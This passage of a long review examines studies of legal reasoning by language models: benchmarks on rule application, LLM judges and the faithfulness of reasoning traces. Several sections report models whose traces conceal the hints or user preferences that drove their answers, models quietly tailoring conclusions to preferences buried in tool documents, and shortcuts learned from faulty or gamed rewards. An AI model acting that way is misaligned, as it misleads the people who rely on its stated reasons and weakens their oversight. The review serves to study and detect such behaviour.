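GPT-5 does not fit this explanation, since its predicted score is 72 per cent and its actual score was 23. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even with eight, the predicted score would be 52 per cent (0.9209⁸). These predictions assume that errors are independent, but GPT-5's score is too low even without that assumption. It misjudged 7.91 per cent of single distinctions, so with eight distinctions per problem, errors at that rate could spoil at most 8 × 7.91 ≈ 63 per cent of the lists, leaving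 at least 37 per cent correct.

Unless the test is flawed, GPT-5 must therefore have judged distinctions less accurately in the combined task. If there were four distinctions, its accuracy on each would have had to fall to about 69 per cent. It may have put too little effort into each one. It wrote an average of 3,189 tokens about a single distinction and 7,025 in the combined task, only about twice as many for perhaps four times as many distinctions.

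The test may also be partly responsible. GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 59, 57 and 55 correct lists, although their scores on single distinctions ranged from 77 to 92 per cent. They may share a weakness, or the solver may, in some common type of problem, apply the rules differently from how the prompt states them. The paper defines downplaying in slightly different ways in its main text, worked example and prompt. Checking GPT-5's wrong answers by hand could help identify the cause.

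Even a genuine collapse would not show surface matching. The models received lists of coded factors, each labelled with the side it favours, rather than a story whose theme could mislead them. In the problem that Zhang and colleagues discuss, gpt-oss-120b wrongly called the defendant's identical product a significant distinction. It had overlooked the defendant's use of invasive techniques in the precedent, which supported one of the same legal issues. The error looks like a failure to follow a long procedure carefully. Surface matching would be more likely in the step where a lawyer reads a story and decides which factors are present, but the symbolic format removes that step.

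### Longer reasoning on wrong answers

The paper's title refers to another finding, that models used more tokens when they were wrong than when they were right. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | One distinction, right | One distinction, wrong | Combined task, right | Combined task, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |
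| Qwen3, thinking | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |

Zhang and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the combined task was negligible. The largest difference, 45 per cent for GPT-5 on single distinctions, is based on only 20 wrong answers.

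They suggest that models may fall into unproductive loops on difficult problems. But wrong answers would also be longer if harder problems took more tokens and were missed more often, even if every extra token helped. Suppose half the problems are easy, take 3,000 tokens and are answered correctly 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard, take 5,000 tokens and are answered correctly 60 per cent of the time. Right answers would then average about 3,800 tokens and wrong ones about 4,800. To find out whether longer reasoning causes errors, researchers would have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problem. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 is closer to such a test, and the reasoning model did far better. The two versions also differ in training, though, so the extra text might not account for the whole difference.

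### Rules with exceptions

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, tested stages of reasoning on problems written in ordinary language. They took 200 simple rules from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and book summaries, then added conditions, exceptions and conflicts in five rounds. Each of their 96 scenarios requires five of the resulting rules, which the model must find in a pool of 200. Yu and colleagues scored three things:

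- Recall is the share of the five required rules that the model cited.
- Precision is the share of its cited rules that it applied correctly.
- The rubric score, out of 100, covers the whole answer, including intermediate conclusions and the links between them.

Another language model did the scoring, and its rubric scores correlated fairly well with those of human graders.

GPT-5.5 had the best rubric score when all five rules came from one kind of source (53.8), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best when they came from several (50.3). Across the 11 models, answers earned 14 per cent of the available points for following the chain of dependent steps, but 91 per cent for not inventing facts. Scores averaged 68 on scenarios whose longest chain had two steps, 40 on those with three and 31 on those with four. But the rank correlation between chain length and score was only −0.29, so other differences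 between scenarios must also matter.

Exceptions were the hardest kind of addition, though only slightly harder than negations. Models correctly applied rules with an exception 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 36 per cent for rules with a negation and 42.7 per cent for rules with a conflict. A rule that the model never cited counts as a failure, so these figures combine finding a rule with applying it.

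In one scenario, unpaid fees accrued interest unless there was a written agreement to hold off collecting them. There was only an email promising to send a draft. The model found the rule and recognised that no agreement existed, but it applied the rule backwards and concluded that no interest was due.

Other results also separate finding rules from applying them. When MiniMax-M2.7 received only the five relevant rules, its rubric score rose from 25 to 41, so it still missed most of the points even though the search had become trivial. Across all the models, 291 answers cited every required rule, but two-thirds of these misapplied at least one cited rule. Some of the misapplied rules may have been irrelevant ones that the model should not have cited. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of Chinese legal practice, reports a related weakness in which models frequently failed to proceed from the legal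 provision to the facts and then to the conclusion.

RuleWeaver probably understates what the models it tested can do, because Yu and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The large difference between the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that these settings could matter a great deal on problems with several steps.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) studied exceptions to exceptions, such as a night-time limit on the bridge rule's exception for patients. Their company, Aethis, develops a rule engine that competes with using a language model directly, so it has an interest in the result. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft regulation. The researchers repeated each of the seven missed questions ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so the errors were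 not random.

Telling the model to check each exemption separately reduced wrongly refused exemptions from seven to four. But the model now wrongly granted 20 exemptions, and its accuracy fell to 65 per cent. A test with only valid exemptions would have shown an improvement.

By April, the model offered under the same name answered 67 of the 68 questions correctly. On a separate set of 20 difficult insurance cases, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort matched the rule engine's perfect score. Simpson and colleagues argue that such unannounced changes are themselves a problem for regulated businesses. The changes also show that the models' trouble with nested exceptions in March was not a fixed limit.

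### Supplying the missing rule

Researchers can also test a stage by doing it for the model, for example by giving it the relevant rule. If the model answers wrongly by itself but correctly when given the rule, it probably lacked the rule. If it still answers wrongly, the error comes from a later step or from misreading the facts.

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tests legal reasoning in stages, using 81 practice cases for the German state law exam. The model has to write a complete legal opinion that identifies the issues, states the requirements of each provision, applies them to the facts and reaches a conclusion. The facts cite about four provisions on average, while the reference solutions cite 52 and run to about 7,000 words. Language models graded the opinions against these solutions.

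In one condition, the prompt included about 91 per cent of the statutes cited in the reference solution. The essay scores of the seven models tested rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. Yet across 32 models, the ability to recite statutes from memory had a rank correlation of 0.92 with essay scores.

If models wrote better essays because they knew the statutes, supplying the text should have helped more. The correlation and the small gain are compatible if stronger models are better at both reciting statutes and writing essays, and Zubaer and colleagues caution that the correlation does not show causation. The statutory text also does not identify the issues a case raises or explain how courts interpret the provisions. The small gain therefore shows that the models lacked something besides the text. That could be rule application, but it could also be issue-spotting or knowledge of doctrine.

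*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, found the opposite. Across 28 models tested between July and October 2026, 86 per cent of failures disappeared when the prompt supplied the governing clause. The results may differ because a single clause can settle a policy question but not a German exam case. The Australian result means that when a prompt omits the rule, a low score is poor evidence that the model cannot apply it.

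When the stages depend on each other, one mistake can cause several more. *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark in which models search through files for rules and evidence, handles this by classifying each failed attempt by its earliest decisive error. If a model never finds the relevant exception, the attempt counts as a retrieval failure, even if the conclusion is also wrong. RuleWeaver counts every type of error in an answer, which gives a fuller description but makes it harder to tell causes from consequences.

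### A pilot on human rights law

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) adapts IRAC by replacing the conclusion with proposed remedies. Its pilot covers the right to water. In one scenario, residents of an informal settlement have a few communal taps that are often dry, while the state spends its money on industrial projects. The model must identify the type of violation, choose the applicable rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

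GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the right rule 72 to 77 per cent of the time, but scored only 18 to 24 per cent on the ranking task, which Thais and colleagues call rule application in their pilot. They acknowledge that this task goes only slightly beyond recall and does not adequately test reasoning about the facts, so the difference in scores may not reflect a large gap between knowing a rule and applying it.

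The ranking task also has a much stricter standard. An answer passes only if its Kendall's τ is at least 0.7. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of rules in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five rules form ten pairs, so an answer with one reversed pair scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and passes, but an answer with two scores 0.6 and fails. Only 5 of the 120 possible rankings pass, so random guessing would succeed about 4 per cent of the time.

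The scores for the other stages are uncertain too, and splitting a task into stages shows where a model fails only if each stage has a sound test. The three models scored between 47 and 71 per cent on identifying the type of violation, but reviewers had pointed out that some scenarios could involve several types at once. For remedies, the researchers calibrated an automatic score against two human raters, who agreed on which answers were good enough about as often as they would have by chance (κ = 0.02).

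### Stating a concept and using it

A model may state a rule correctly and still fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a line that fitted it, and then recognised that its line did not rhyme.

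Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. In their framework, an interpretation of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is correct. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still fail elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

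"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tests whether models can define a concept and then whether they can apply it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example and 40 per cent when editing one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models misclassified about 27 or 28 per cent of the examples.

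The argument is weakest in its use of definitions as keystones. Many law students can recite the definition of hearsay but miss it in an exam question, so a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either. Some of the official answers are also debatable, because experts had to decide whether posts from an online forum showed psychological biases. The results still show that, for these seven models, all since superseded, a correct definition was weak evidence of the ability to use it.

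A newer experiment found a similar gap in reasoning about what people know and believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified mental states correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions that required it to apply them. The gap varied across models and tasks, and changing the prompt or training the model further partly closed it. A model can therefore have an ability that it does not use under ordinary conditions. Similarly, in the Chinese judgments, a hint about timing helped models choose the right version of the law.

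### Machine-checked proofs

Zhang and colleagues say their results show fundamental limitations in language models' reasoning. Mathematical results from 2025 are strong evidence against a general limit. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, earning gold-medal scores. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. Other AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof fails if any necessary step is wrong, so these systems must be able to produce a long argument without an error that invalidates it.

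Success in mathematics does not show how reliably language models handle legal problems, because a checker such as Lean can reject any number of bad attempts and keep the one that works. If each of GPT-5's attempts at the combined task had an independent 23 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one correct list about 93 per cent of the time. Unless the solver could identify a correct list, someone would have to recognise it among the ten candidates. Repeated attempts also help less when the errors are systematic, as with the 70 consecutive failures on the spacecraft questions.

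Most legal problems have no such checker. Once someone has entered that the minibus passenger was a patient, a program can check whether a conclusion follows, but it cannot determine whether a passenger on his way to the dentist counts as a patient. A model can therefore misclassify him in every draft, with no check to catch the error.

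## Reading the model's reasoning traces

A person can read the model's reasoning about whether the man on his way to the dentist counts as a patient, which is a judgment no program can check. The reader may want to know whether that reasoning is sound or whether it is faithful. Sound reasoning picks the right rule, covers its conditions and draws conclusions that follow. Faithful reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates the two questions because a model can faithfully record what it relied on and still be wrong.

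In the bridge example, a model might write that the ambulance may cross because ambulances are always exempt. That reasoning is unsound, but it may faithfully describe the surface matching that produced the answer. Another model might write a sound analysis of the weight limit and the exception that is unfaithful because the model had already reached its answer in some other way.

### What outside researchers can see

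The word "reasoning" can refer to several kinds of text, and researchers cannot see all of them.

| Kind of text | When the model or provider produces it | Can outside researchers read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning trace | Before the answer | Yes for models they can run themselves, no for OpenAI's |
| Provider's summary of the trace | With the answer | Only what the provider returns, which may be nothing |
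| Reasoning within the answer | As part of the answer | Yes |
| Explanation requested afterwards | After the answer | Yes |

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, measured how much of GPT-5.4's reasoning is hidden from a lawyer using it. OpenAI charged them for an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, usually more than the visible answer contained. OpenAI never released that reasoning, and the summary it provided was empty in 7 to 50 per cent of cases. Raina and colleagues therefore graded only the reasoning within the answer.

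Open-weight models, which developers release for others to run, let researchers read the whole native trace. Most of the faithfulness experiments below use such models, so their results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

People's stated reasons can also fail to match their decisions. In their war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT to explain its decision in one paragraph, as the original researchers had asked the judges to do. Three of those judges voted to reverse the conviction, although their explanations suggested they meant to affirm it.

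### Turning judgments into a marking scheme

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents a marking scheme for legal reasoning built from 24,406 judgments of Korean district courts. The dataset, LEGIT (Legal Issue Trees), covers civil and administrative cases in which the law leaves the judge no discretion over the final order. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts of each case and arranged the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions in a tree. The researchers then checked and corrected the 300 test cases by hand.

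In one case, the beneficiary of an insurance policy sues the insurer after a death. The demand for payment is the root of the tree. Below it is the question of whether the policy covers the death, which it does only if the death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would count as external, but an existing illness would not.

The model receives the facts and the demand, and must predict the court's order and give its reasoning. It earns 5 points for the right order. If the tree has N issues below the root, the model also earns 2/N points for each issue it mentions, and another 3/N if it decides that issue as the court did. For example, if there are four issues, a model that predicts the right order, mentions three issues and decides two of them correctly scores 5 + 3 × 2/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 8 out of 10.

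GPT-4.1 had the highest score of the 12 models, 5.71, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The total is hard to interpret because it mixes outcome and reasoning. A model would score 5 if it predicted every order correctly but mentioned no issues, or if it analysed every issue perfectly but got every order wrong.

The individual errors are more informative. Lee and colleagues call it a decomposition error when a model fails to identify the sub-issues, and a deduction error when it identifies them but reasons wrongly about the facts. In the insurance case, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B made a decomposition error because it never listed the three conditions for an accident. o3 made a deduction error when it wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the cause of death was choking. Surface matching could produce that mistake, because choking resembles a typical accident, but o3 may just have given the report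 too much weight.

Both kinds of error were associated with wrong conclusions on the larger issue higher in the tree. Lee and colleagues infer that mistakes spread up the tree, but difficult cases could also cause mistakes at both levels independently.

The researchers also trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with the LEGIT score as its reward. It decided more issues correctly and predicted more orders correctly, but it mentioned fewer issues. The researchers suggest it learned to avoid doubtful points, where a mistake would be penalized more than an omission. A reader who looked only for errors in its reasoning would have missed these omissions. Supplying relevant statutes and cases, without the extra training, improved all three parts of the score, by about 0.4 points in total.

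### GPT-5.4 and the European Court of Human Rights

Raina and colleagues studied freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In these cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and asked it to write an assessment and predict the ruling.

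The researchers tried three prompts. One gave no guidance on method, one set out the four steps written by a legal expert, and one had GPT-5.4 work out the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the Court's own in 22 cases and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive each step was. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the assessments in the same way.

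| Prompt | Steps present, per cent | Comprehensiveness, students | Comprehensiveness, models | Correct rulings, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96 | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82 |
| Expert's steps | 100 | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77 |
| Steps from the Court's guide | 99 | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77 |
| Always predicting a violation | n/a | n/a | n/a | 77 |

GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, while the Court cited about 13. It never cited a paragraph that did not exist, and it found 81 to 86 per cent of the available paragraphs that the Court relied on. But it also cited many paragraphs that the Court did not cite, so its overlap with the Court's citations, measured by F1, was only 0.51 to 0.53.

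Raina and colleagues conclude that the assessments are complete in structure but shallow in substance. The students' average scores of about 4 out of 5 do not obviously support "shallow", but a close reading of individual cases gives better evidence. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted this because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose copies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed that practical point. It also wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful, but moved on to the next step even though an unlawful interference is already a violation. The input was partly at fault because it did not mention that the parties agreed the interference was lawful.

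The prompts that improved the reasoning did not improve the predictions. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always predicted one would have scored the same as two of the prompts and within one case of the third. The researchers found that GPT-5.4 was biased towards predicting a violation, though the equal scores do not prove that it always did so. Only five cases went the other way, so the test had little chance of revealing more skill.

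Across all the rated assessments, comprehensiveness had almost no correlation with a correct prediction (r = 0.08). Raina and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. However, the correlation may understate the connection, because a narrow range of scores and unreliable scoring both weaken correlations. Most ratings were 4 or 5, and the students agreed on exact scores little more often than they would have by chance.

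### Recurrent failures

Several other studies sort legal reasoning errors into types. *LEGO* (2026), like *RuleTrek*, classifies each wrong answer by its earliest decisive error. Seven types accounted for 91.4 per cent of errors. Confusion between legal concepts made up about 8 per cent, and inconsistent reasoning about 5 per cent.

*BenGER* (2026), a test of German law, found different failures in stronger and weaker models. The strongest models often wrote more than 2,000 words but earned no more than half marks for applying the law to the facts. Open-weight models more often argued methodically from the wrong provision. The written reasoning rarely contradicted the final decision, which suggests that outright contradiction is not the main problem.

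*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to classify errors. It found that 71 per cent involved losing track of which facts or values fed into which condition, and almost none were arithmetic errors. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) began with human analysis of answers about civil procedure, then automated the analysis. The two studies' error categories differ too much to combine their percentages.

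They also describe the errors in the written reasoning but not their causes. A model might argue from the wrong provision because the story resembled a typical case under it, which would be surface matching, or because it did not know the right provision. Changing the story while keeping the legal result the same would help distinguish these two causes.

*Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Calais, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studies how models can pass bar exams yet show recurrent reasoning flaws. It looks for instability in the models' answers instead of errors in their text. The test uses 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam, with explanations by law professors. Each model answered every question seven times, first with no help and then with more of the explanation each time: the facts, the issue, the names of the laws, their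 content, their application and finally the conclusion.

A question counts towards a model's "stable accuracy" only if the model answers it correctly all seven times. Some mid-sized models scored up to 30 percentage points lower on this measure than on the unaided questions, while GPT-5.2 remained highly stable. Gemma 3 4B scored 45 per cent without help and only 82 per cent when the prompt contained the conclusion. In the remaining cases it failed to match the stated conclusion to the right option, and a lack of legal knowledge cannot explain those errors.

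Stable accuracy can never exceed unaided accuracy, because the unaided answer is one of the seven that must be correct. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right each time would have a stable accuracy of about 70 per cent (0.95⁷). But chance does not seem to explain all the instability, because the instability persisted when Calais and colleagues took a majority vote over three runs with the options shuffled.

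### Can a language model grade the reasoning?

Grading legal reasoning by hand is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Lee and colleagues compared LLM judges with two groups of Korean lawyers, who graded 44 responses. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lawyers agreed with each other at 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, around the commonly recommended minimum of 0.67, but Gemma-3-4B reached only 0.20.

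If these scores include the 5 points for the final order, which leave little room for disagreement, agreement on the reasoning alone may be lower. The researchers checked one judge against the lawyers' grades and found it too lenient. It gave credit for an issue when the answer discussed a similar but different legal concept. A judge that makes this mistake is matching on the surface and will tend to miss the same fault in the model it grades.

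The results for the European Court of Human Rights look worse. On comprehensiveness, the three LLM judges agreed with each other more (α = 0.41) than the three students did (α = 0.09). But the rank correlation between each LLM judge's scores and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

The students' disagreement limits what this comparison can show. If one student's rating has a reliability of 0.09, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three ratings a reliability of 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not far below this. Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low α to the narrow range of their ratings, but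 a narrow range would also lower the judges' correlations.

LLM judges seem to do better with specific questions and a reference answer. When Lee and colleagues asked for a single score from 0 to 10, the judges agreed with each other less than when they marked each issue separately, even though the prompt for the single score included the full judgment. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a strong correlation between human scores and those OpenAI's o1 gave to approved Brazilian bar exams with evaluation guidelines. Even a perfect grader could establish only that a model's reasoning is sound, and it would take an experiment to find out whether that reasoning produced the answer.

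### The hint test

In a hint test, the researcher asks the same question with and without a cue that should not affect the answer. Suppose a model's answer is that the empty ambulance may not cross. The researcher then asks again, adding that the bridge supervisor thinks it may. If the answer changes to match the supervisor's view, the hint probably changed it, and the researcher checks whether the trace cites the hint as a reason. The trace is unfaithful if it justifies the new answer by the urgency of the ambulance's journey and never mentions the supervisor. If the answer stays the same, the researcher learns little about the trace. Some answers change by chance, so a careful researcher repeats the question without the hint.

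*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) traces such tests to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. In one of their experiments, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". Models such as GPT-3.5 then tended to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

Those models did not produce native traces. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In most of these cases, a reader could not have learned from the trace what changed the answer.

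*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues that revealed a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

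A trace passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the cue came from a tool rather than the user's message. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for only seven of them.

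Answers matched the preference between 43 and 58 per cent of the time. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue might match it about half the time. Some matches may therefore have been coincidences, in which case the cue had no influence that the trace could have disclosed. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but the cue still may not have determined which side the model took. The exact rates also depend on the grader. GPT-5.6 Luna found more admissions than Claude Haiku 4.5 for every model, although the main findings were the same with both graders.

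If the pattern holds in legal work, a lawyer should worry most about preferences buried in a file. A model that reads a client's emails might lean towards the client's preferred conclusion and present it as a neutral reading of the contract.

A failed hint test shows that a trace can leave out a decisive influence, but not how often this happens when nobody has planted a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) observes that each such test targets one shortcut, and proposes a more general standard. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the trace, so that once the trace is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer. A trace that only stated the answer, such as "the ambulance may cross", could also meet this standard, so the standard does not ensure that a trace contains reasons.

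### Changing the authority, the facts or the trace

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) introduces a faithfulness test for law and applies it to seven open-weight models. The test keeps the facts of a human rights case but changes the article in the question. In the paper's example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. This may violate Article 8, on private life, but hardly amounts to torture under Article 3. A model that finds a violation under both articles may be responding to how bad the facts sound.

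The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 30 to 77 per cent of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43 to 50 per cent of contract cases. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because the correct verdict often stays the same. Each main sample had 30 cases, half of them with a positive answer. If the state had violated Article 8 in 15 cases and Article 3 in none, a perfect model would change its verdict 50 per cent of the time. On that pair of articles, six models changed their verdicts 31 to 59 per cent of the time. Rewording the question alone changed 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts in the five models tested for this. Cases selected so that the correct verdict had to change provide better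 evidence, and Sadhu and colleagues report that their finding still held in those cases.

They also tested models on CaseHOLD, in which a model chooses the missing holding of a cited case. Replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22 per cent of choices. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness because the rest of the passage is often enough to identify the holding, as the earlier experiments with invented names suggested.

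*JPO* (2026) trained a system to predict criminal judgments, using explanations written by a teacher model that could see the correct judgment. Without further instructions, the teacher reasoned backwards from that judgment. *JPO* then required it to reason forwards from the facts. The system trained on these forward explanations predicted criminal sentences better. It also updated its judgment more often in 500 test cases where legal experts had changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs.

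*JPO* treats this as evidence that the traces drive the predictions. But a system can respond correctly to the facts without using a trace, as the one-line spreadsheet formula for the bridge does. To test whether the trace drives the prediction, a researcher has to change the trace, for example by replacing "four tonnes" with "three tonnes" in the model's working and letting the model continue. If it still said that the ambulance may not cross, the altered line probably did not determine the answer, although the model might also have reread the question and corrected the mistake.

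*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues paraphrased models' reasoning traces or inserted mistakes into them. They found that larger, more capable models seemed to depend less on what they had written.

### Detecting an early decision

If a model settles on its answer before it reasons, its trace may only justify that answer. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) calls this "premature closure" and looks for traces in which the model never seriously considers an alternative. A reader could miss premature closure if the model decided early but then wrote a balanced discussion.

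Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measure the decision itself. They cut off the trace after each step, force the model to answer, and look at the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Their measure of confidence is

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. C is zero when one token has all the probability and becomes more negative as the model grows less certain. With four equally likely tokens it is −1.39, and with 97 per cent on one token and 1 per cent on each of the others it is about −0.17. The researchers plot C over the course of the trace and calculate the area under the curve, so a model that is confident from the start gets a high score.

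They tested the method on mathematics and code, with three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In the second, they trained models on data with a hidden clue, such as a question number that equalled the answer. In the third, the training program also rewarded faulty answers, such as any number divisible by five. When a question included a hint, they counted a correct answer as a shortcut if the model answered incorrectly without the hint.

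Confidence tended to be high early when the model took a shortcut, and to rise gradually when it did not. The table compares this method's F1 scores (maximum 1) with those of GPT-4o reading the traces of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Shortcut | Maths, GPT-4o | Maths, confidence | Code, GPT-4o | Code, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint or stated answer | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Hidden clue | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
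| Faulty reward | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The comparison somewhat favours the confidence method, because the researchers set its cut-off using examples of the same shortcuts. Even so, the method detected the hidden clue far better than GPT-4o, which had only plausible-looking text to judge from.

All the models had only three or four billion parameters, and none of the tasks was legal. The method also needs the model's probabilities at intermediate points, which outsiders cannot get if the provider hides the trace. Early confidence does not necessarily mean surface matching, since an experienced lawyer would also see at once that an empty four-tonne ambulance may not cross. In law, the method would be more useful on cases where the familiar answer is wrong, to see whether models that settle on an answer early make more mistakes.

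### Does a duty to give doctrinal reasons constrain the model?

Judges must justify their decisions in terms of legal doctrine, the established rules and tests for a question. Some legal theorists think this requirement constrains judges, while others think the stated reasons cover for decisions made on other grounds. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tests whether doctrine constrains language models, using 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly.

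Models received a short description of each case and had to predict and justify the ruling. In the baseline condition, they received nothing else. In the doctrinal condition, the prompt set out the Court's four-stage test and told them to use it in their reasoning. Four more conditions supplied material from the Court's guide to its case law: relevant passages, a map of how the doctrines relate, both together, or both combined into an outline of the questions to answer. Reasoning quality was scored from 0 to 1, with most of the score coming from LLM judges. The table shows averages across seven models or settings, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro.

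| Condition | Correct rulings, per cent | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73 | 0.64 |
| Doctrinal test in the prompt | 75 | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 80 | 0.68 |
| Map of doctrines | 87 | 0.71 |
| Passages and map | 90 | 0.71 |
| Combined outline | 96 | 0.78 |

Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect, but the large gains came from supplying legal material. Requiring the model to reason in doctrinal terms had no significant effect by itself. The estimated gain was two points with a standard error of about three, so a moderate benefit or a small harm is also possible.

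The baseline already required a justification, so the experiment compares doctrinal reasons with freely chosen ones rather than with none. Models may also have applied the Court's test without being told to, as GPT-5.4 did in nearly all the freedom-of-expression cases.

The retrieved material may have helped for reasons other than constraint. The guide dates from 2025, so it may already have described some of the rulings. GPT-5 at high effort wrote the combined outline, so weaker models also had help from a stronger one. Specific references to precedent raise the quality score, and retrieved passages make them easier to provide.

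The study also reports a composite score, on which passages from the guide appear to improve reasoning by 0.15 instead of 0.04. According to the text, this score equals the quality score when a model retrieves nothing. But the published composite scores for those conditions are only three-quarters of the quality scores, which exaggerates the benefit of retrieval.

Engel and colleagues were concerned about political bias and parties manipulating the model, but these treatments introduced neither. A direct test would add a partisan cue to the case and check whether requiring doctrinal reasons reduced the cue's effect. If models followed the cue as often with the requirement as without it, and justified the result in flawless doctrinal language, the reasons would not be constraining them.

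### When the model needs to write out the steps

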